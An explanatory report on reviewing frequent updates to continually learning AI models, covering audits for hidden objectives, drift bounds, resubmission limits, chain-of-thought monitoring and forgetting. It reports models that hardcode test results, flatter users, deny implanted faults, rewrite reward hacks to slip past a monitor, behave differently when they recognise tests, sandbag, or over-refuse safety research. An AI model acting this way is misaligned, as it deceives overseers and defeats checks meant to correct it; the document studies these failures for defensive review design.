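Anthropic lists the results of this and later exercises on its own models:

| Model or models under audit | Investigators | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective | four human teams | three found it |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, with prompts that gave it odd behaviors | an automated agent alone | found 7 of 10 |
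| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4, subtly misaligned by realistic training | an automated audit and a brief human review | rated all four worse than normal versions |
| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained to undermine Anthropic, and two harmless ones | a person with an automated agent | found all three, with no false alarms |
| A model whose fault depended on a memory file | Anthropic's alignment audit | missed it |

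The first of these exercises was the only one in which Anthropic worked extensively to make the trait hard to discover, so the later successes are less impressive than they look.

The failure matters most for a master and its instances. The model introduced bugs into code, but only after it had worked with the same memory file over several sessions. The auditors never saw this, but Anthropic's monitoring of live use detected the harmful behavior, and its monitoring of training data detected the material that had produced it, which is a good argument for having more than one check. Instances of a master keep notes, so testing a candidate only with an empty memory matches its instances' situation only on their first day. Reviewers should also test it with copies of real memory files that are months old.

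### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

To compare auditing tools on a larger scale, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as deferring to users who are wrong, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. They used two ways of teaching each behavior and two ways of training the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models. An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The researchers counted an audit as a success if any guess was right, and repeated each audit 16 times.

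With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a helper model to write many varied texts for the audited model to continue outside the usual chat format, raised this to 58.0%. How the model acquired the fault mattered at least as much as the tools. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on models that had learned the behavior from transcripts demonstrating it and had the stronger version of that training.

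A channel that trains on instances' transcripts is closer to the harder case. But nobody would intentionally train a candidate master to deny its faults, and before they were trained to deny it, Sheshadri and colleagues' models often admitted their behavior when asked. So it is worth taking a few minutes to ask a candidate directly whether it has any unusual aims, though a denial would prove very little.

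Investigators can also have the evidence and misread it. In the model that hardcoded test results, one tool picked out internal features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for hardcoding. These success rates could underestimate what a real review would achieve, since it would use stronger investigators and more time. They could also overestimate it, since the researchers implanted each behavior with narrow training, and a habit that accumulates over fifty updates may be more diffuse. Real reviewers also can't look up which of ten guesses is correct.

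### Comparing internals with the old master

Reviewers who have both the old master and the candidate can run them on the same prompts and compare their activations. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues (2025), who gave an AI agent the differences between a model's activations before and after further training. The agent identified the subject of that training much more accurately than agents that could only question the model. If a candidate's records were all about software but its activations had shifted in a direction associated with flattery, a reviewer would know to check it for flattery. But Minder and colleagues studied narrow training, whereas a month of work from thousands of instances would change a candidate in many ways at once, most of them harmless or useful.

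The tools in AuditBench that read or alter a model's internals gave mixed results. They were used on a single model without an earlier version for comparison, which is harder than comparing two masters. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier document-trained models, but made it slightly lower than with chat alone on the models with stronger training against confession. None of them helped to find one of the behaviors, giving only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. Several of the tools read the model's activations on generic prompts, where that behavior would probably leave little trace.

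The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that if researchers knew which internal features make a model refuse harmful requests, they could check after every update that those features still worked. The check might give a warning before the model's behavior changed. The initiative acknowledges that mature methods for following such features through training don't exist yet. Even with those methods, a feature could remain intact while the model learned to use it less often.

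### Release in stages

A small release lets reviewers see how a model behaves in real work, which no test can do. Anthropic reports that the most concerning behavior of early versions of Mythos Preview appeared when its staff used the model in complex settings, not in the evaluation suite. The company did not know how risky the model was when it first released it internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar sequence, in which a model needs one safety review to move from sandboxed research to employee use and another before public release.

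A staged release also partly overcomes the limits of sampling. If instances of a master do a million tasks a day and 1% of them run the candidate, a fault with a rate of 0.1% will occur about ten times on the first day. Someone still has to notice it, and while a crash will lead to complaints within minutes, a deleted test may go unnoticed until long after the release is complete. Anthropic also warns that use by its own staff may be less varied and less adversarial than its other tests, so a pilot may not reveal behavior that appears only in strange or extreme situations. The pilot's monitoring software may also be out of date, because Help Net Security notes that monitoring rules remain based on the old model's behavior until someone updates them.

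Rollback can limit the harm from problems that reviewers missed only if somebody has the authority to order it. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers found that the leading companies' public documents name a role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but no role that can withdraw that approval. A company may have assigned this job privately, but an operator that releases a new master every week would need to assign it in advance. The operator should also keep records from the pilot out of the next round of training until the candidate has final approval, because a rejected candidate could otherwise influence its successor.

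### Why the previous version is a poor yardstick

All these checks need a standard of comparison. The previous master is the obvious choice because it is current and has already passed review, but selection can work in steps smaller than any reasonable limit on the difference between them. In the earlier calculation, a weak correlation moved a goal trait by 0.088 standard deviations per cycle. Suppose reviewers reject any candidate that differs from its predecessor by more than 0.1 standard deviations, or from a fixed early version by more than 1.0.

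| Cycle | Distance from the previous version | Distance from the fixed reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.088 | 0.09 |
| 11 | 0.088 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.088 | 1.06 |
| 50 | 0.088 | 4.40 |

The limit of 0.1 never triggers, even after fifty cycles. The limit of 1.0 triggers at the twelfth.

The fixed reference also makes measurement easier. Suppose reviewers measure the trait in 100 instances of each version. If the instances vary with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/100), or about 0.14. Neighboring versions, one cycle apart, differ by only 0.088, so reviewers couldn't distinguish the change from chance. After twelve cycles, the total change from the fixed reference is more than seven times the standard error.

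The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls for "drift bounds" on the same principle. A released model would have to stay within a measurable distance of the state that evaluators tested, and crossing the limit would automatically trigger a new evaluation. Choosing what to measure is difficult. A limit on the total change in weights does not distinguish the time-zone lesson from a habit of deleting tests, and Feng and colleagues found that keeping a student's weights close to their starting values increased hidden transfer. Separate limits on particular behaviors make more sense, though they cover only the behaviors that reviewers choose to track.

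A drift bound also allows drift below its limit. By the time the alarm sounds at the twelfth cycle, eleven masters with slightly changed goals have already gone into use. The bound does limit how far the goals can change before someone has to explain the change.

### When the reference grows old

A master approved two years ago contains no information about software released since then. The latest candidate will differ from it in thousands of ways, and the operator will have wanted most of those changes.

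Reviewers can separate wanted from unwanted change by writing down the expected changes before training. The time-zone lesson should change how the candidate diagnoses tests that fail at night, but not how often it deletes tests. If that rate changes, reviewers should find out why. Context distillation allows a more exact check, in which reviewers compare the candidate with the old reference given the approved lessons in its prompt. Any difference between the two comes from something other than the lessons, such as a flaw in training or a trait hidden in the transcripts. The full list of lessons will eventually be too long for one prompt, so reviewers would have to test one subject at a time.

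Some requirements stay the same even when the right answers change. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan recommends metamorphic testing, which checks whether a model treats two cases alike when the difference between them shouldn't matter. Traffic laws may change between 2025 and 2030, but a self-driving car should obey them the same way by day and by night in either year. A reviewer could similarly check whether a candidate handles a failing test the same way for a patient customer and an impatient one. This check needs no reference answer, but a candidate that deletes tests for every customer would pass it, so it can only supplement a fixed limit on deletions.

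An old master is a file, so reviewers can also run it on tests written after they approved it. OpenAI did something like this with its tests of monitorability, which measure how well an observer can detect misbehavior from a model's reasoning and actions. It ran the full set on models going back to o3 and added the results to those models' published system cards. Without such reruns, reviewers can't tell whether a change in score came from the model or the test.

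That leaves changes that nobody predicted and that aren't clearly bad. For example, a candidate might have become blunter with customers, and some customers might prefer it. Chan borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's image of beliefs as a web, in which experience readily changes the outer beliefs while the central ones hold firm. She leaves open how to decide what belongs at the center of a model. In a reviewed channel, people would have to decide this, preferably before they see a candidate they want to release.

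The operator will eventually want to adopt a newer reference. If it does so after every alarm, the count resets to zero each time, and the goal trait can still move 4.4 standard deviations in fifty cycles. Also keeping the original reference, with a separate and wider limit, would prevent this.

### The gate as a source of selection

Developers rarely throw a rejected candidate away. They revise it and try again, and this changes what a pass means. Suppose a faulty candidate has a 5% chance of passing. If developers submit it 20 times and the attempts are independent, the probability that it passes at least once is

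1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Suppose also that one candidate in ten is faulty at the start and that a sound candidate passes 95% of the time. If each candidate gets one attempt, about 0.6% of the released masters will be faulty. If each gets up to 20 attempts and revision never removes the fault, the share rises to 6.7%, even though the tests and reviewers are no worse than before.

In practice, the attempts wouldn't be independent. If the same tests detect the same fault every time, resubmitting the candidate doesn't help, and 64% is too high. If developers use each rejection to adjust the candidate until it satisfies the tests, the chance of passing can rise with every attempt, and 64% may be too low. They may do this in good faith, believing they are repairing the fault when they are only removing its symptoms in the tested situations.

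Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite records of reward hacking that Anthropic's monitoring reliably caught, to make the hacking less noticeable. After one attempt, the monitoring still rated every tested hack as severe. When the model could revise up to ten times and see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks were no longer rated severe. Anthropic considers the repeated version unrealistically hostile, because it doesn't train its models against this monitoring. A review that allowed unlimited resubmissions and gave detailed feedback would be closer to that version than to the single attempt.

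Limiting resubmissions is the most direct remedy. With three attempts instead of 20, the faulty candidate's chance of passing falls from 64% to 14%. The limit has to cover all candidates with the same origin, because otherwise a developer could make a small change and call the result a new candidate. Requiring an explanation of the fault before accepting a repair also helps. Anthropic says that for subtler problems it applies a fix only when it is confident it understands the cause, and that it has deliberately left some behaviors alone because it had not investigated them enough. The cause may have no obvious connection to the symptom. When one of its models refused too many requests about AI safety research, Anthropic traced the refusals to an imbalance between existing training datasets and corrected that, without training the model on AI safety research.

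### Tests that developers do not train on

Anthropic also separates the material for finding a problem from the material for fixing it, much as machine learning researchers divide data into training, validation and final test sets. Suppose an audit reveals that a candidate deletes tests. Reviewers would write a small, fixed evaluation that reproduces the problem, and engineers would use it to compare possible repairs. The training data for the repair would come from situations that appear in neither the evaluation nor the audit, and nobody would use the audit again until the repair was finished.

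Keeping the final audit's tests from developers makes a pass more meaningful, but each result developers learn gives them some information about those tests. If they learn only whether a candidate passed, 20 submissions reveal at most 20 bits, while a detailed report on each failure could reveal most of the test. Reviewers therefore need to replace held-out tests from time to time.

Chan warns that if developers evaluate a learning model continually, it may adapt to the evaluations, especially if they become part of the signal it learns from. This could happen by accident in a reviewed channel, because a test session looks much like a work session. If an operator collected both, it would train the next master on the tests meant to evaluate it. The operator can easily leave out the test sessions by using the log of where each record came from.

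### Candidates that recognise a test

Held-out tests lose much of their value if a candidate can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic's models sometimes recognized evaluations and changed their behavior, according to the company's 2026 Risk Report, as covered in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Anthropic thinks they may do this more often than researchers can detect. A model might also deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous abilities to improve its chances of release or reduce its monitoring.

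The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that a model could learn, without anyone intending it, to associate formal, systematic questions with safety testing and respond to them more cautiously. If a candidate behaves differently in tests for any reason, the statistical limit for the 3,000 clean tests describes only its behavior in tests.

To measure how recognising a test affects behavior, Anthropic suppressed Mythos Preview's internal signals associated with that recognition and repeated some of its evaluations. Some misaligned behavior, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions, became modestly more common, while the effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. That is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic has no direct evidence that the method would reveal a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test. Anthropic gives more weight to monitored use by its own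 staff, because that work is real. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking how often models recognise tests and for thresholds that would block further progress.

### Keeping detectors out of training

A monitor can lose its value in a similar way. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor that reads it can sometimes detect a bad intention that doesn't show in the final answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls this a promising but possibly fragile opportunity and recommends that developers consider how training decisions affect it. A model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to produce it while keeping the bad behavior.

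The usual reply is never to train against a detector that reviewers intend to rely on. Companies have found this hard to do. Anthropic had a policy against such training, but a technical error gave the software that calculates rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The same error affected two earlier models, and Anthropic doesn't know how much difference it made. OpenAI discovered a similar accident in some of its own training. Its analysis presents evidence that the models' reasoning remained as useful to monitors as before, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with that analysis.

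Such mistakes last longer when models learn from the transcripts of earlier models. Anthropic explains that Mythos Preview did this early in its training, and that those earlier models had learned from still earlier ones. The chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. An operator who stops using a detector in training can therefore still pass on the effects of having used it years earlier.

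Screening training data raises the same problem in a less obvious form. If a monitor removes 90% of the bad records, the candidate still learns from the 10% that the monitor could not recognise as bad. If reviewers then use the same monitor to judge the candidate, it will probably miss the behavior learned from those records. The data screen and the candidate monitor should therefore work in different ways, and whoever designs one should know as little as possible about the results of the other.

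### Reviewers with different blind spots

Adding reviewers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 5% of faulty candidates and their errors are independent, only 0.25% will get past both. But a second reviewer doesn't help catch faults that fall in a blind spot it shares with the first. Instances of the master all started with the same weights and so share blind spots, which makes them poor reviewers of its successor, however many of them there are.

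Anthropic has looked for signs that its models cover for one another when they grade or monitor other models. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of them chosen at random or by other methods that did not depend on a model's scores. They found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering. The result is weaker evidence about blind spots that people share with the models. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers describe how those could develop: as agents write more of a company's code, tests and documentation, reviewers come to judge what is normal by the agents' work, and any consistent blind spot ends up in the tests that should catch it. An operator could keep a set of tests that people wrote before the channel opened and not let instances revise it.

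Outside reviewers are a partial answer. Most safety testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models, according to Business Standard, and companies that use outside reviewers can depend on the same one. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary from October 2026, recounts how one evaluation firm, Irregular, traced incidents at several of its customers to a single faulty test scenario. In OpenAI's case, the model attacked a real website because an environment that should have been isolated was connected to the internet. The commentary recommends recording every evaluation, including the version run, its configuration, who approved it and what changed. An operator that discovered a faulty test could then find every master that had passed it.

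### Putting the evidence into one argument

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, would make review a condition of further training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI can easily become as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new and complex behavior emerges as models become more capable. By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had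 introduced.

The main advantage of a safety case for a candidate master would be that it required reviewers to connect each claim to its evidence. "The candidate does not delete tests" would have to become something like "the candidate deleted no tests in 3,000 difficult repairs, with both empty and old memory files, on its second submission." Readers could then see that this result allows a failure rate of up to about 0.1%, and could ask what happened on the first submission. A safety case can't supply missing evidence, and a well-written one might persuade reviewers to accept weak evidence.

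OpenAI's guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning. A company that updated its master by distilling lessons or averaging weights would need to write its own requirements for those methods, including limits on how far a candidate may move from a fixed reference and how many times developers may submit it.

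## How much adaptability does review cost?

A review that takes a month and allows few resubmissions also holds back useful lessons. An operator can lose the value of what instances learn in four ways. A lesson may arrive late, the gate may reject it by mistake, the transfer method may drop part of it, or training on it may damage an ability the master already had. Review causes only the first two. An operator with no gate would still have the other two, and its master would probably lose more old abilities because nobody would block a candidate that had lost one.

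### What a month's delay costs

If a lesson's value halves every h days, the share left after a delay of D days is

2^(−D/h)

Suppose the time-zone lesson has a half-life of 60 days, because companies gradually fix the fault themselves. A 30-day review leaves 71% of its value, while a five-hour cycle like Cursor's leaves 99.8%. Other lessons age at very different rates. The half-lives here are invented:

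| Lesson | Half-life | Left after 5 hours | Left after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to work around a service outage | 1 day | 87% | almost nothing |
| A fault in the newest release of a program | 7 days | 98% | 5% |
| Comparing time zones when tests fail at night | 60 days | 99.8% | 71% |
| Checking a result before reporting it | 5 years | over 99.9% | 99% |

General working habits can easily wait a month. A workaround for an outage can't wait that long, but it would be useless in the master weights because the outage will be over long before the next update. A customer's preference for brief reports may last for years, but only that customer's instances need it, so it can stay in their notes.

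The formula overstates the loss because the instance that learned the lesson keeps using it during the review, but it also understates the loss by leaving out the wait before review begins. If the operator collects records once a month and then reviews them for 30 days, a lesson waits between 30 and 60 days, and on average about 60% of its value is left.

A newly discovered security flaw is the hardest case, since every day of delay may do harm. The operator could send all instances a short warning after a quick check and put the lesson through full review later.

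### Good lessons that the gate rejects

A cautious gate rejects some good changes because it can't distinguish them from ones that scored well by luck. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) studied this with small language models whose instructions another model kept editing. Its gate gives the old and new versions the same problems and ignores any that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 when only the new version is right and by 0.5 when only the old one is, and accepts the edit if the score reaches 20. A worthless edit has at most a 5% chance of being accepted.

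An edit that wins eight times in a row is accepted. An edit that wins 60% of the problems on which the versions differ is also a real improvement, but its losses shrink the score faster than its wins raise it, so it has a less than even chance of acceptance however long the test lasts. If the gate instead multiplied the score by 1.2 for each win and 0.8 for each loss, it would eventually accept the edit, after about 150 such problems on average. A gate therefore needs more testing to miss fewer small improvements.

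In one of ZayxShawn's experiments, the available improvement was about 18 percentage points. The statistical gate gained 14 of them and accepted no harmful edits. A greedy gate, which accepts any edit that raises the score, gained all 18, but 17% of the edits it accepted were harmful. A stricter version of the statistical gate sometimes missed the real improvement.

Over many rounds of updates, a careful gate can increase how much an agent improves. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared gates for agents that edit their own prompts, tools and memory. With a greedy gate, 45.59% of accepted updates made the agent worse, compared with 2.78% with their own gate. Agents also improved more with their gate than with earlier statistical gates. Similarly, *SAGE* (2026) reports that a statistical gate raised the final score on a mathematics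 test from 34.15 to 48.78. So for ordinary skills, the benefits of some review seem to outweigh any loss of adaptability, because later updates build on whatever harmful changes are kept.

Gao and colleagues avoid excessive caution partly by accepting updates that may be slightly worse than the current version, up to a set limit. These small losses could add up, so this gate would also need a fixed reference. Gao and colleagues also use a language model to decide how much evidence each update needs, which would be risky if that model were an instance of the master.

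These experiments measured only task performance, which software can score easily. There is no comparable estimate of how many good updates a review of goals would reject. If the review rejects 5% of sound candidates, as in the earlier example, a weekly schedule would lose two or three a year. Most of the lessons in a rejected candidate would come back in the next one, so each mistake would delay them by about a week.

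When each candidate carries many lessons, rejecting a whole candidate over one bad lesson discards many good ones. If a batch contains 100 lessons and each has a 1% chance of being bad, 63% of batches will contain at least one bad lesson. When only one is bad, removing it before training saves the other 99.

### Learning that damages old abilities

Transfer loses some of what an instance learned. On software tasks, for example, distillation kept about 65% of the gain from experience. Transfer can also overwrite what the master already knew, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a network answers an old question by adding two weights, both 0.5, and the right answer is 1. A new question depends only on the second weight, and training on it raises that weight to the correct value, 0.9. The old answer then becomes 1.4. Lowering the first weight to 0.1 would have kept both answers right,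 but training left it unchanged because the new question doesn't depend on it. Replay, which mixes old examples into the training, would have lowered the first weight as well.

Researchers describe the difficulty as a trade-off between stability, which means keeping old abilities, and plasticity, the capacity to learn new ones. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) gives figures for a model that learned 1,000 new facts while the researchers varied the size of each training step:

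| Step size | Score on new facts | Score on other questions | Error on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 12 |

The smallest steps left the model unchanged. Larger ones taught it more facts but ruined the rest of its knowledge, and the largest destroyed both. The trade-off also depends on the method. When the researchers updated only a small part of an added memory layer, the model scored above 0.7 on the new facts with a mathematics error below 1.5. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) also found little forgetting with this approach, though the balance between learning and forgetting still varied by task. An operator should still check such methods for hidden transfer, because Feng and colleagues found that the limits on weight changes they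 tested increased it.

A master can lose good behavior as well as skills. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes a benchmark in which training models on one task after another weakened both their general ability and the effects of their safety training. A master could therefore delete tests more often even if no instance had learned to and no score rewarded it. In the Price equation, this would be part of the change in transfer.

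The survey also reports that some forgetting is recoverable because the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task. A little retraining may then restore the ability, if reviewers notice the loss. They may miss it because, according to *CapTrack* (2026), most forgetting tests cover only a small fraction of what a model can do.

Repeated training can also make a network worse at learning anything new. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found this in models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. The decline began later in larger models, but size alone seemed unlikely to prevent it. A master's test scores might stay high while its ability to learn declined, so reviewers could give the candidate and the fixed reference the same short training on an unfamiliar task and compare how much each improves.

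### Three rounds of learning from experience

A weekly channel would repeat these losses many times. In *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of context distillation with two small models that answered questions by searching the web and using other tools. In each round, the current model worked on questions from a set of 15,000, and a language model turned the records of that work into written lessons. The current model, with those lessons in its prompt, then taught the next version.

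The smaller model answered 16.6% of questions correctly on WebWalkerQA, a test of web searching, before any of this training. Its later scores depended heavily on the method:

| Who wrote the lessons | Lessons in the teacher's prompt | Student trained on | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | same list throughout | teacher's attempts | 21.0% | 18.7% | 8.5% |
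| DeepSeek-V4 | same list throughout | teacher's attempts | 25.9% | 31.0% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | same list throughout | its own attempts | 29.0% | 22.5% | 19.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | chosen for each step | its own attempts | 35.0% | 32.4% | 31.5% |
| The model itself | chosen for each step | teacher's attempts | 29.0% | 28.5% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | chosen for each step | teacher's attempts | 30.6% | 30.7% | 33.1% |

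In the first two set-ups, the model ended up worse than before it learned anything. Chen and colleagues traced such failures to three causes. One was that some lessons were too specific. In a separate comparison, lessons that recorded details of single attempts helped at first, but the model later fell below its starting level. About 94% of those lessons contained names or phrases from one particular question, and fewer than 4% stated a reusable strategy. More general principles lasted better, so all the experiments in the table used them.

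Giving the teacher the same list of lessons at every step caused a different problem, because advice about when to stop searching was in the prompt before the search had begun. By the third round, a model trained this way answered without looking anything up in 63.82% of cases. Models whose teachers received only the lessons relevant to each step never did this.

The last cause was training on the student's own attempts. A teacher can correct individual moves in an attempt that has already gone wrong, but these corrections don't show the student what a good attempt looks like from the start. After one such update, the student's attempts averaged 21.9 turns, compared with 4.5 for its teacher.

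Chen and colleagues therefore recommend general principles, chosen for each step, and training on the teacher's successful attempts. This kept the model's ability stable, but most of the gain came in the first round, and the next two added only 2.5 points. An operator who compared the methods after one round would have chosen the one that scored 35.0%, but its score then fell. We also can't tell from three rounds of web searching what would happen after fifty updates to a general-purpose master.

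The recommended method may also be worse at keeping out unwanted traits. It keeps only attempts that succeed, so any trait that helps attempts succeed becomes more common in the training data. It uses forward KL, which passed on rare faults faster in experiments by Li and colleagues. Chen and colleagues warn that more stable learning could also reinforce bad behavior, and they recommend human oversight, filtering records and auditing lessons.

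A gate would have reduced the damage in these experiments, since the operator could have kept the best earlier version. Reviewers might even have predicted the collapse. In the second set-up, the round 2 model had the best score, 31.0%, but it scored only 14.1% with its new lessons in its prompt. With those lessons, it became the teacher for round 3, and its student scored 12.8%. In rounds 2 and 3, all eight students whose teachers Chen and colleagues also tested scored within four points of the teacher, so testing the teacher before training would have predicted the candidate's score well.

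### Notes and skill files

Many of these losses come from changing weights, so an operator might prefer to keep lessons in notes or skill files, which are written instructions for particular kinds of work. Letta, a company that builds memory for AI agents, points out that people can read such text, compare versions, delete mistakes or restore an earlier version. It also argues that developers could not feasibly repeat the careful data selection and testing of ordinary training every time an agent learned something. Letta has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but text does have these practical advantages. Text can also outlast a model. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites two projects in which skills developed with one model were useful to other models.

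Text memory can also lose information when it is summarised. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* found that a model's accuracy on facts from an earlier conversation fell from 90.1% to 43.2% after the first round of summarising alone. Old lessons can also be applied to tasks they don't fit. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a shared memory that causes a rule for one kind of programming fault to be applied to tasks of another kind.

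Files are also easy to copy. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes an agent that keeps everything it has learned in files and starts new agents with the same files, so it can reproduce its character without stealing any weights. This makes memetic spread easier than it would be with lessons stored in weights. The operator can reduce the risk by letting instances write only to their own notes and requiring a review before anything enters a shared file.

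### Can text replace changes to the weights?

If text memory were good enough, the master would need few updates, and slow review would reduce adaptability only slightly. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks text memory has a fundamental limit. In the discussion of his post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he imagines training a language model on data with every trace of linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that it could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books.

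Byrnes's reason is that the ideas build on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors, for example, without first understanding matrices. A language model processes the text through a fixed number of layers for each token it produces, and Byrnes thinks that is too few steps to build up a whole new subject. Its weights don't change between tokens, so it has to start again each time. A human student's brain does change over weeks of study, until sentences that once meant nothing become easy to read.

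A commenter replied that a model can write down what it has worked out, so later steps can start from a clear explanation, and that training could teach the model to write explanations that suit it. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain clear explanations, and that the model's notes are just more text it doesn't understand. The commenter also argued that much useful work, perhaps including automating AI research, needs no new ideas as deep as linear algebra. Byrnes said nobody had run his experiment.

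*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that storing what instances learn as text notes is practical. Suppose a model can read a million tokens at once and needs half of that space for its current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, the remaining space will last 50 days. By then a better model may be available, which can inherit the notes and shorten them. If the model wrote only 1,000 tokens of notes a day, the space would last 500 days. The post also predicts that companies will improve general intelligence through ordinary new releases, so instances need to remember only the details of their jobs.

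For most jobs, the case for text seems stronger. The time-zone lesson combines ideas the master already has, and so do most of the things an employee learns about a company. Byrnes's argument matters more for research that creates new subjects. If he is right, context distillation would also fail there, because a teacher that can't understand a new subject from its prompt can't pass it on. The operator would have to train directly on the material. Reviewers could read it, but they couldn't preview its effects by putting it in the approved master's prompt.

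### A two-speed design

An operator can use text for quick learning and the master's weights for slow learning. Some neuroscientists describe the brain similarly, with the hippocampus storing new experiences quickly and the neocortex absorbing them gradually.

In such a design, the airline's instance writes the time-zone lesson in its own notes on the first day. The notes have a size limit and expire unless someone renews them, which restricts how far an instance can move from the approved master. Within two days, a reviewer checks the lesson against the original record, tests it on the approved master and adds it to a library that all coding instances can read but not change. With a half-life of 60 days, the lesson still has about 98% of its value after those two days.

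The operator then watches how the lesson performs. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends comparing an agent that has its memory with an identical agent whose memory has been reset. If the lesson still helps after three months, the operator can distil it into a candidate master, which goes through full review. Most lessons would never need to be distilled.

In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea by alternating between improving a model's prompts and training its weights with reinforcement learning. The combined method matched the performance of weight training alone with as little as a third of the examples, and the model's behavior drifted up to 70% less from the original's. In one test, they trained models on mathematics and then on checking facts. The model trained only through its weights learned almost nothing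 about checking facts, while the model trained with the combined method did about as well as one that had never been trained on mathematics. When the task changed every 200 steps, the combined method gained 21.3 points on the second task, compared with 2.6 for weight training alone.

These results support the division of labor, but Tiwari and colleagues had no reviewers and chose prompts by how well they scored. A flawed score could select bad habits in the prompts as well as in the weights. An operator using this design would need to review changes to the shared library too, even if that review were quicker than the one for the master weights.

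Keeping approved lessons as text would also let the operator return to an early approved master every year or so and train it once on all the lessons that are still useful, instead of adding another update to a long chain. This would undo the forgetting and hidden changes from earlier updates, but it would require more computing power and a full review of the result.

### Would competition shorten review?

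Suppose one company takes 30 days to review each update and a rival updates every five hours. If lessons lose half their value every 60 days, the rival gets about 41% more value from each lesson, which would be a strong reason to hurry. If the slower company also has a text library with a two-day review, the rival's advantage falls to about 2%. This two-speed design therefore weakens the pressure to hurry, as long as text can convey most lessons. The pressure would remain in fields where it can't.

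Companies also have reasons to prefer updating weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that customers might pay for models that keep training on their internal documents and discussions, because such a model could know the company better than any employee. Once customers expect this, the product is out of date while each update is under review. *Prosaic Continual Learning* notes that as the time between releases shrinks to a day or an hour, replacing the model becomes the same as learning continuously. A month-long human review can't be completed between releases that close together.

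Competition probably won't remove every check. A company that releases masters with broken skills will lose customers, so it has its own reasons to test ability, and the experiments with statistical gates suggest that such testing improves results. Goal tests are more likely to be dropped, because they take longer, rarely find anything, and are hard to repeat for every update, and because much of the harm they prevent would fall on people outside the company. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that realistic tests would have to include months of memory, and that companies might skip this and hope simpler tests are good enough.

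OpenAI released its sycophantic update even though its testers were uneasy about it. A company would find it harder to resist doing the same if a competitor were releasing new master weights every day. A minimum review period for all companies would remove much of the advantage of skipping goal tests, if someone could check that companies complied.
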